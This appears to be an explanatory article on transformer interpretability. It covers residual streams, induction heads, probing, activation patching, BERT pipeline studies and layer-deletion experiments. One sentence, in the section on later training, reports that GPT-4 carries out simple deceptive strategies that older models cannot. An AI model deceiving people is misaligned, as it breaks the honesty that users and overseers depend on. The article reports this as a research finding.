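# Why deep transformers behave as if they understand text, and why this is not yet explained

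## How a stack of layers turns text into a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every item that could come next. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. A transformer sends the text through a stack of layers that have the same structure and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. The weights start as random values, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to whatever actually came next in a very large body of text.

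That recipe includes nothing about grammar, meaning or logic. Yet the resulting models show *comprehension-like behaviour*, which means that their responses depend on what a text says and not only on its wording. The term leaves open whether the models understand anything.

Grammatical agreement is the simplest case. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" has responded to the structure of the phrase.

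A harder case is tracking who did what to whom. "The lawyer sued the doctor" and "The doctor sued the lawyer" contain the same words but swap the *agent* (the one who acts) and the *patient* (the one acted on). "It was the doctor that the lawyer sued" changes the word order but keeps the roles of the first sentence. A model that names the right defendant for all three sentences has kept track of the roles.

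Another such behaviour is following an argument. Suppose a text reads: "The ferry never sails in a storm. The forecast for Friday is a storm. So don't count on getting home on Friday." If we change the first "Friday" to "Thursday", the conclusion keeps its wording but loses its support. A reader who follows the argument will notice this, and a model that shows this behaviour will detect it too.

Current models clearly behave as if they understand text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how language models reached near-perfect scores on a series of increasingly hard reading tests, and then gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The models in use in December 2026 are stronger still. People disagree about how to describe this achievement. Keller and Eisenmann distinguish accounts on which a system understands if it performs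 well enough from accounts on which it also needs suitable internal representations. Good performance settles the question only on the first kind of account, because the second also requires examining the model's internal representations.

### From words to vectors

This section follows the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" through the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by today's standards, but its layout is still typical.

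A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, sometimes in odd places. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The cabinet phrase becomes five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector of 1,600 numbers, called the *embedding*, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position.

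There are now five vectors, one per token, and each of GPT-2's 48 layers changes all five. A token's vector, to which every layer adds its output, is called its *residual stream*, and the vector's value after a particular layer is a *hidden state*. The vector for "cabinet" initially contains information only about that word and its position. After the last layer, the model predicts the sixth token from this same vector, so the information that the subject was "keys" has to reach the "cabinet" position before then.

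### What one layer does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as two steps, attention and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ stands for the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens as they enter layer $l$, and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size.

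Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. It consists of several *heads* that run side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad j \le i$$

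where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the values $v_j$ with these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. The condition $j \le i$ means that a token receives information from itself and from earlier tokens, never from later ones.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that queries and keys determine *where* information comes from, while values and the output matrix separately determine *what* gets copied. In the example, a head at "cabinet" could put most of its weight on "keys" and copy the information that the noun is plural. Elhage and colleagues observed heads of roughly this type, which copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words and so help with pronouns and verb endings. Whether GPT-2 handles this phrase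 in exactly this way would have to be tested separately.

The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long, so 6,400 for GPT-2), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading in which each of the intermediate numbers, called *neurons*, is a detector. On this reading, a neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its response. For example, a neuron that responded to "plural subject, verb expected" could add a vector that favours "are". MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues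 say they have had much less success explaining MLPs than attention.

Both steps add to the stream and neither replaces it. Unrolling the equations over $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

so the final vector is the embedding plus everything that any layer contributed. What an early layer adds stays available to all later ones unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. The equations do not force a later layer to make any use of it, though.

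### The output and the training signal

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, which gives one score, or *logit*, for each of the 50,257 vocabulary items. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$y = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_L)\, W_{\text{out}}), \qquad \text{softmax}(z)_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Training compares these probabilities with the text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it. Making the training text as probable as possible therefore comes to the same thing as making the following loss as small as possible, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights:

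$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log P_\theta(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "are" comes next, that position adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The algorithm computes which direction each weight should move to lower the loss and moves it slightly that way. Since no token has access to later ones, a single pass over a document yields a prediction at every position, and the model trains on all of them at once. This efficiency is much of why transformers could train on so much text.

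### What later training adds

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a *base model*. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

The assistants most people use have had further training. Keller and Eisenmann describe the main kinds. In instruction tuning, the model trains on specially formatted examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Reasoning models get additional training to write out their working before they answer. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that instruction tuning can use the same language-modelling loss as before, so it changes the data more than the objective. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, because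 it rewards a response for its quality rather than for matching existing text.

GPT-2 is a base model, so whatever it does comes from next-token training. If a commercial assistant follows an argument that GPT-2 fails to follow, the cause could be size, data or later training, and often nobody outside the company can tell which. Keller and Eisenmann face this problem in studying deception. GPT-4 carries out simple deceptive strategies that older models fail at, and it remains unclear whether size, data or later training is responsible.

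### Why depth limits the number of steps

All the heads in a layer start from the same $h_l$. None of them can use what another head in that layer has just found; that has to wait for the next layer. So if step B needs the result of step A, B has to come later in the stack. GPT-2 can do at most 48 attention steps one after another, however long the text is. A longer prompt adds more positions that work in parallel, but no further steps in sequence. (When a model writes, each new token starts a fresh pass that takes the earlier output as input, so a model that writes out its working can go beyond the limit of a single pass.)

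Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that have attention but no MLPs. With no layers, the model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds rules that link an earlier token, the current token and the next. Because where a head attends is determined separately from what it copies, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

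A second layer makes something new possible. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Say a tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has already appeared once, and the text has now reached a second "D". The computation then goes as follows:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at every position attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the stream. The hidden state at the earlier "urs" now contains the information that "D" came before it.
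2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "D", and its keys from the information that the first layer copied. The best match is therefore the position of the earlier "urs".
3. The head attends to that position, copies "urs", and so raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

A single layer cannot do this, because the key at the earlier "urs" can reflect only "urs" and its position. A head in an earlier layer must first add information about the preceding token. Elhage and colleagues also ran their induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words go together are no help there.

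Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) quantified the gap between one-layer and two-layer transformers in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if it has not occurred before. A one-layer transformer can solve it only if its size (heads times vector width times bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only logarithmically with input length.

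### Three ways to look inside

Most of the evidence on what layers do comes from three methods.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. To test whether GPT-2's hidden states encode the subject's number, researchers would collect hidden states at "cabinet" from many sentences, half with "key" as subject and half with "keys", train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new sentences. Keller and Eisenmann report that a probe of this type, using layer 12 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

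The *logit lens* applies the model's output map to the hidden state at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, with examples from GPT-2. When the input breaks off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" at the middle layers and the correct continuation, "oregressive", at later ones. The lens shows how close a hidden state is to a particular next token, but nostalgebraist noted that it does not reveal information that doesn't look like a next token. The lens also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and got readable predictions from earlier layers by training a small correction for each one.

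A *causal intervention* changes part of the computation and measures the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and measure how much the probability of "are" falls relative to that of "is". *Ablation* is cruder and sets the head's output to zero. Only causal interventions can show that the model uses a component, and they have given good evidence on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced them to chance at learning artificial token sequences from the prompt, while ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

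The same method also shows that it is easy to overstate the role of induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that ablating the strongest induction head in a 70-million-parameter model lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Another type of head carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving antonyms. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), a comparison across twelve models found that these heads matter more than induction heads for learning from a few examples, especially in larger models. The induction head is a clear case of one layer building on another, but it is probably not the basis of everything a model learns from its prompt.

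Interventions also have weaknesses. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes "self-repair", in which other components compensate for one that researchers have switched off, making it look less important than it was. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) adds that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would stay the same if another component changed too. In a direct test on one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for those two heads, but other pairs would need their own test.

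In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a stand-in for the whole model by replacing the MLPs with units that are each active on few inputs and are easier to label. They trace which units feed which, then perturb the original model to check the result. The stand-in for an 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The method takes the attention weights as given, so a trace shows what information moved between tokens but not why it came from those particular tokens.

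### Two questions

For an open model, anyone can inspect every weight and hidden state, and the equations above specify exactly how one leads to the next. It is still unexplained what the successive layers compute and why next-token training produces weights that lead to comprehension-like behaviour, when the loss depends only on the probability of the next token. The additive form of the stream allows each layer to build on the results of earlier ones, as the induction head does, but it also allows most layers to make only small corrections to a nearly complete prediction. The effect of training is unclear even for induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes their mechanism as relatively well understood, but describes as unclear when they form in training on ordinary language and which properties of language make them form.

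## The view that layers build up meaning step by step

On one view, a transformer's layers do different jobs in a fixed order. Early layers identify the words in the text, middle layers determine how the words fit together grammatically, and later layers determine what the sentence means.

There is a good argument for expecting layers to build up meaning step by step. To tell who sued whom in "The doctor sued the lawyer", a model has to connect each noun to "sued" in a different way, which is easier if it has already identified "sued" as a verb. If the tokenizer has split a word into pieces, the model has to combine them first. Since each step uses the result of an earlier one, the steps should appear at increasing depth. Older language software was designed to work this way. One program labelled parts of speech and passed its output to a parser, which passed the parse to programs that assigned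 roles and resolved pronouns. People in the field call this the classical pipeline.

The argument is inconclusive because a network can also take shortcuts. In "The dog ate the biscuit", it can tell what ate and what was eaten from the words alone, without parsing the sentence.

### The 2019 evidence from BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for this order in BERT, a transformer from Google. BERT is trained to predict words hidden from a text using the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Every token can therefore receive information from later tokens as well as earlier ones.

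Their method, *edge probing*, turns many kinds of grammatical annotation into one kind of question. A classifier gets the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and has to supply a label. Given the vectors for "sued" and "the lawyer", for instance, it has to answer that the lawyer is the patient. The classifier never receives the rest of the sentence, so any information about context must already be in those vectors. Tenney and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained such classifiers for eight tasks:

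- parts of speech
- constituents (is "the lawyer" a noun phrase?)
- dependencies (which word is the subject of which verb?)
- named entities (is this a person, a place or an organisation?)
- semantic roles, such as agent and patient
- coreference (does "she" refer to the doctor?)
- proto-roles, which are finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose
- relations between nouns, such as cause and effect

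They then measured in two ways where in the 24-layer version, BERT-large, the information for each task sits. In the first, the classifier receives a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights itself. If $h_{l,i}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after $l$ layers, the classifier's input is

$$v_i = \gamma \sum_{l=0}^{24} s_l\, h_{l,i}$$

where the weights $s_l$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer under these weights:

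$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{l=0}^{24} l \, s_l$$

For the second measure they trained a series of classifiers. The first has access only to the embeddings, the next to the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up the stack. Let $\Delta_l$ be the improvement in score when layer $l$ becomes available. The *expected layer* is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{24} l\, \Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{24} \Delta_l}$$

Suppose adding layer 2 raises a probe's score by 6 points, adding layer 10 raises it by another 2, and adding any other layer leaves it unchanged. The probe's expected layer is (2 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 8 = 4.

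The tasks followed roughly the classical order, with parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version of BERT gave the same general ordering, with each task at about the same relative depth.

Results for the semantic tasks were much less concentrated in particular layers than results for the syntactic ones. For proto-roles and noun relations, the mixing weights were close to uniform and the score rose slowly through nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents this information badly or whether meaning is just harder to localize. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Their explanation is that shallow statistics are enough for many easy examples, and only the hard ones need later layers.

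Individual sentences did not always follow the order. In a baseball report beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the 12-layer model first labelled "toronto" as a place. A few layers later, the role probe identified Toronto as the thing that got "smoked", and the entity label then changed to organisation, meaning the team. The role decision, which comes late in the classical pipeline, apparently helped to correct the earlier entity decision. But the probes show only the timing, and nobody intervened on the role information to check that the entity label depended on it.

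A next-token model would have to make this correction differently. The vector for "toronto" could reflect the earlier word "smoked" but not the later word "playoffs", so anything the model computed from the later words would have to go into those words' vectors.

### Finding a tree in the vectors

Edge probing tests one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the hidden states contain the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. Their blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In a dependency tree, each word attaches to the word it depends on. Part of the tree for this sentence is a simple chain:

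was — chef — ran — to — store

The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Chef" is one link from "was", although it is six places away in the sentence. "Store" is four links from "was", even though the two words are adjacent. A model that treats the chef as the one who is out of food has to respond to something like distance in the tree.

A *structural probe* is a matrix $B$ that maps the hidden states into a new space. Training chooses $B$ so that squared distances in that space match distances in the tree as closely as possible:

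$$\min_B \sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\, d_{\text{tree}}(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \,\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the sentence. Squared distances can fit the tree exactly. If each link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, "was" can sit at (0,0,0,0), "chef" at (1,0,0,0), "ran" at (1,1,0,0), "to" at (1,1,1,0) and "store" at (1,1,1,1). The squared distance is then 1 from "was" to "chef", 3 from "chef" to "store", and 4 from "was" to "store", which equals the number of links between each pair in the tree. To read off a tree for a new sentence, one computes the squared distance between every pair of words and joins the words by the set of links with the smallest total length.

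Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for BERT and for ELMo, an older network that is not a transformer, but not for simpler baselines. This suggests that the probe was not just learning to parse by itself.

The method also works on next-token models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and on BERT-large. The probes recovered grammatical links far better than distances between the raw hidden states did, and the predictability of the words made little difference. But the probes were strongly biased towards linking nearby words. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In very deeply nested sentences, the probes did no better than the raw hidden states.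 Either the models represent such structures poorly, or they do so in a form that a single matrix cannot extract.

### How much the order depends on the measurement

The structural probe shows that syntax is present in the hidden states. The step-by-step view also requires layers to build up meaning in a particular order, and the 2019 evidence for that order has two serious weaknesses.

The tasks differ in more than their linguistic level. They also differ in how much text each example requires. An adjective usually stands right beside its noun, while a pronoun can be twenty words from the name it refers to. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) grouped the test examples by this span and recomputed the expected layer for each group in the 12-layer BERT. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and noun relations, including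 longer spans raised the expected layer. So a task may appear to be processed in late layers because its typical example covers a lot of text.

The clearest case from Slobodkin and colleagues compares dependencies with named entities. Within every range of span lengths, dependencies had the lower expected layer. But if the test set contains only long dependencies (nine tokens or more) and only short entities (three to five), dependencies have the higher one. By varying the mix of span lengths, the researchers could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

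Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so that number still leaves most rankings impossible whatever the mix. Some pairs of tasks must also keep the same order throughout. The result undermines the exact sequence from 2019 more than the idea that the tasks have an order.

The other weakness is statistical. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object to averaging layer numbers because these are ranks, not quantities. The average also doesn't show how widely a task's gains are spread across layers. A task that gains equally at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, and so does a task that gains equally at layers 12 and 13 and nowhere else. Gains on the semantic tasks were more spread out, so their higher averages may partly reflect that spread rather than later processing. When Niu and colleagues correlated the two 2019 measures with the classical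 order, the expected layer matched it very well (*r* = 0.93), but the centre of gravity matched it only weakly (*r* = 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks). They conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

They also built a probe that learns a separate set of layer weights for each sentence, and ran it on ten other tasks. Surface tasks, such as estimating sentence length, drew on lower layers than the rest, but syntactic and semantic tasks did not separate by layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the expected order and 0 is none, the full set of tasks scored 0.50, and the score fell to 0.13 without the surface tasks. The preferred layers also varied a lot from sentence to sentence and from one training run of the probe to the next.

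Part of that failure may come from how the tasks were labeled. The ten tasks include tense and subject number, which are labeled semantic, but Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. If they are, the test was partly comparing syntactic tasks with each other.

Even a single task can be spread across layers. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the classical order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. But when they broke part-of-speech labelling down by word class, their probes identified nouns in early layers, kept improving on verbs for more layers, and got worse at identifying adjectives and adverbs towards the end.

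### Joining the pieces of words

Evidence from next-token models now supports the first step of the supposed sequence much more strongly than probes can. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studies how Llama2-7B reassembles words that the tokenizer has split.

They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them, for example "poor" into "po" + "or", so that they could compare the results with those for the intact word. They measured success by the cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point the same way) between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state of the intact word, near the end of the stack. This similarity tracks the model's behaviour quite well. Among the 20% of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the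 20% with the lowest similarity.

Only some splits work. "Po" + "or" was close to "poor" (0.91), but "err" + "or" was not close to "error" (0.48). Both end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry information from there to the last piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of a single attention step at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, then measured how far this moved the failed run towards the successful run's word ("poor" in this example). Copying the output of the second layer's attention step closed 53% of the gap on average over about 6,400 such pairs, more than any other single component at any layer.

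They then reversed the design and used pairs that share the *first* piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which works, and "fo" + "od", which doesn't. Now copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Together, the two experiments indicate that attention brings a signal about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the current one. Scaling the MLP's output up from zero improved the result smoothly, so the MLP does not seem to work like a lookup that either finds the word or doesn't.

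Busigin and Pinter ran the same test on pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", to check whether attention in this layer just moves information between any two neighbours. Copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

Longer words take a few more layers. Words in two pieces were mostly complete by layer 2 and words in six pieces by layer 6 (counting from zero), with the middle pieces passing the signal along. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested. Most took one to five layers, but models that learn a separate vector for each position, like GPT-2, took five to ten.

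This is composition in order, because the model assembles the word in its early layers and later layers can then use it. The method doesn't work for a rare name like "Dursley", which is always split into pieces and so has no intact version to compare with. Whether the model handles such names in the same way remains untested.

### Phrases before clauses, but only in BERT

If layers build meaning upward, small phrases should form before whole clauses. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tests this by combining the structural probe with the expected layer. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the link between "positive" and "reviews" lies inside a phrase, while the link between "film" and "received" connects the main verb to the rest of the sentence. The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences to measure the depth at which the probe recovers each kind of link.

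In both sizes of BERT, links inside phrases appeared in earlier layers than links to the main verb, as the step-by-step view predicts. In the small and medium versions of GPT-2, however, the two kinds of link had nearly the same expected layer, so phrases and clauses seemed to form in parallel.

The objection about spans applies here too, since links to the main verb often cross more words than links inside a phrase. But the GPT-2 runs used the same set-up, so distance alone does not produce the order. The direction of attention is a likelier reason. BERT's vector for "film" can take up information about the later word "received" at any layer, while GPT-2's never can. No one has tested this explanation directly, and two small models from 2019 are a weak basis for generalising. Still, results from BERT may not hold for the models people use now.

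*Derivational Probing* also reports that timing matters for grammatical agreement. When the 12-layer BERT got the verb wrong, the links to the main verb tended to form too early, while in the 24-layer version they tended to form too late. Each model made fewer than 20 errors in 1,000 sentences, so this is suggestive at most.

### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

The largest model in this line of work is DeepSeek-V3, a next-token model with 671 billion parameters. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) bases its main results on comparisons between sentences that match in one respect and differ in another, rather than on trained classifiers.

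They started from about 2,000 short English sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules". They matched each sentence with a *syntax twin*, which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning ("We can barely see the stars"), and with a paraphrase that has a different structure ("The rules must be followed with care"). At each layer, they then tested whether the model arranges the matched sets in the same way, for example whether the twins of two nearest neighbours among the originals are also close to each other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

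The syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors of their last six tokens were laid end to end. Averaging the vectors instead loses word order and gives lower scores. The paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their scores fell clearly only at the last layer. So similarity of meaning does build up with depth, but syntax is present throughout rather than being a phase that ends before meaning appears.

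The early start is less surprising than it looks, because much of a part-of-speech sequence can be determined from the words alone. In BERT, Tenney and colleagues found 89% of part-of-speech labels correct before the first layer. Such a sequence also captures little of syntax. "The lawyer sued the doctor" and "The doctor sued the lawyer" have the same sequence, so the measure reveals little about how the model works out grammatical relations.

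Acevedo and colleagues next tried to take syntax or meaning out of the vectors. If many sentences share a structure but nothing else, their average should keep what the structure contributes while the different meanings roughly cancel. They call this average the *syntactic centroid*, $S$. For meaning they averaged the vectors of each sentence's translations into six languages, from Arabic to Turkish, which gives a *semantic centroid*, $T$. To remove the syntax from a sentence vector $X$, they subtracted the part of it that points along $S$:

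$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

and likewise with $T$ for meaning. Subtracting the whole centroid would be a mistake. If $X$ hardly points along it, the subtraction adds a new direction to a sentence and its paraphrase alike, and makes them look more similar than they are.

Removing the matching centroid lowered the corresponding similarity considerably, and usually by more than removing a randomly chosen centroid did. Removing syntax also noticeably lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, but removing meaning left the similarity between syntax twins largely intact. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends on structure in a way that structure does not depend on meaning, since, for example, a noun's position relative to the verb affects what the sentence says.

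Their second test complicates this. They trained a classifier to identify a sentence's part-of-speech sequence from 96 possibilities, and separately checked how often the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences nearest to the original.

| Removed from the vectors | Names the right sequence | Finds the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |

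In this test, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. The same happened in two smaller models, Qwen2-7b (0.91 to 0.92) and Gemma3-12b (0.55 to 0.64). This may be because paraphrases differ in structure by design, so removing syntax makes a sentence less likely to sit close to others that share only its form. In both tests, much of the meaning could be removed while the syntax stayed readable. Whether removing syntax also damages meaning depends on the test, so the asymmetry is not yet a firm result.

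The two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers, so they leave most of what the vectors contain undescribed. Meaning also peaks at different depths in different models. In Gemma3-12b, the peak comes much earlier than in the other two, and a dip follows.

### What holds for next-token models

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Among the 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to read, the middle layers are the most common location. The review describes syntax as stronger in those layers but not exclusive to them, and favours a gradual, overlapping transformation over a strict pipeline. The evidence is lopsided, since BERT and its variants supply 58% of the results and 69% of the papers deal only with English.

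The first part of the 2019 account holds up best in large next-token models. Busigin and Pinter's interventions show that early layers join word pieces in a wide range of these models, which is causal evidence that Tenney and colleagues did not have. The general shift from form towards meaning also holds up, but the evidence is only correlational: representations of paraphrases grow more alike with depth in all three models that Acevedo and colleagues compared.

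Experiments contradict the idea that layers process text in separate stages. In DeepSeek-V3, information about sentence form persists through the layers where meaning is strongest, and GPT-2 does not finish representing phrases before it starts representing the clause that contains them. The more detailed claim, that layers handle constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference in that order, was already doubtful for BERT, and none of these experiments establishes it for a large next-token model.

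All the probing results are also limited because a layer can contain information that the model does not use. For example, in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) could tell from the hidden states who is to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", even where the model's own answers were often wrong. Deleting or skipping layers tests the step-by-step view more directly, because a strict sequence of stages should fail when one of them is missing.

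## The view that most layers refine the same prediction

Removing a single middle layer from a transformer usually does little harm. This is evidence against the idea that the layers form a strict sequence of stages. It supports the view that most layers do roughly the same kind of work, each making a small correction to a prediction. On this view, a deeper model predicts better mainly because it makes more corrections.

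This is possible because the layers' contributions to the residual stream are added together. If eighty layers each contribute a vector that points in roughly the right direction, with an error of its own, then removing one barely changes the total, just as dropping one of eighty noisy measurements barely changes their average.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using models with 12 to 48 layers from GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models for research. In one experiment they deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream passed unchanged to the next. In another they swapped two neighbouring layers. They then compared the altered models' predictions on a million tokens of text with those of the intact models.

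The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers lost less. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of steps, because a swap makes one layer run before the layer that normally prepares its input.

The first and last layers behave differently. Without its first layer, a model spreads its probability thinly over many tokens and its predictions become useless. Swapping the last two layers does similar damage in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding rather than a normal layer.

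From these and other measurements they propose four stages:

1. *Detokenization.* Early layers join nearby tokens into words and names.
2. *Feature engineering.* Layers up to about the middle build features from the context but make little progress towards a specific next token.
3. *Prediction ensembling.* From about the middle, many components together turn those features into candidates for the next token.
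4. *Residual sharpening.* The last layers remove leftover features and adjust how confident the prediction is.

This account combines the two views, with layers building in the first half of the model and refining the prediction in the second. Heads in early layers attend more to the five preceding tokens than later heads do, which is the evidence for the first stage and fits Busigin and Pinter's work on split words. For the later stages, Lad and colleagues counted *prediction neurons*, MLP neurons whose output strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and *suppression neurons*, which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber them.

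Lad and colleagues tested whether such neurons work as a group by training probes to tell from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single-neuron probe, and sometimes better than the model's own prediction. This is weak evidence that the neurons work as a group, since a probe with more inputs will usually do better even if the neurons work separately.

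Lad and colleagues also warn that averaging over many tokens can hide effects on particular kinds of token. This is a serious problem for every experiment of this type. If a layer determines whether the prediction is correct for one token in 500 and has no effect on the rest, deleting it lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, even if no other layer can do what it does.

### Removing up to half of the layers

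Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the last token's hidden state on entering the block and on leaving it:

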